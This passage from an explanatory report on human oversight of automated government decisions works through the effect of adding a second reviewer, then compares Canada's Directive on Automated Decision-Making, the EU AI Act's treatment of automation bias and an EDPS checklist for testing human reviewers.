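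The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how disagreements are settled. If two reviewers have the average rates from the test and make mistakes independently, letting either one overturn the machine would fix about 479 errors in the 6,000 files but spoil about 527 correct decisions, which is worse than no review. Requiring both to agree before overturning it would fix only about 182 errors but spoil only about 14 correct decisions. The net gain of 168 is nearly three times that of a single reviewer, for twice the wages. Real reviewers share many of their mistakes, so a second one would change the results less than this.

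### What governments require

In 2022, Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before using it. Some policies, including Washington State's law on facial recognition, did require assessments of accuracy and fairness.

Canada has adopted much of the approval process. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels of impact. Before launch, a department must publish an impact assessment and prepare to test the data and model for bias. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. From the second level up, outside experts usually review the system, and the department publishes their findings. The department's most senior official approves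 systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at the fourth.

This approval happens within government, without a public vote. For the highest-impact systems, the 2023 text also requires a way to verify that staff have completed their training, but it doesn't require verifying that they can catch the system's errors. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the changes, but nothing specific about testing reviewers. The directive doesn't cover private companies. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that Canada's general AI bill died before the 2025 election. It also reports that a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 omits AI but includes duties for some automated decisions.

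The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The Act's Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The EDPS goes further in its 2025 report, which recommends enough time for each review, training on known failures, regular outside audits, standard measures of how well overseers perform, and public evaluation and approval before a system is used. In May 2026 it turned many of these ideas into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which includes a maximum workload per shift, planted anomalies with a record of each reviewer's speed and accuracy, and periodic tests of reviewers working without the system.

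The checklist also advises against launching any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. That makes sense if staff would constantly have to correct a bad system, but it could also rule out a good division of labour. The benefits agency's machine passed 30% of claims to staff, and together they made fewer mistakes than either would have made alone. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, so none of them has to run these tests.
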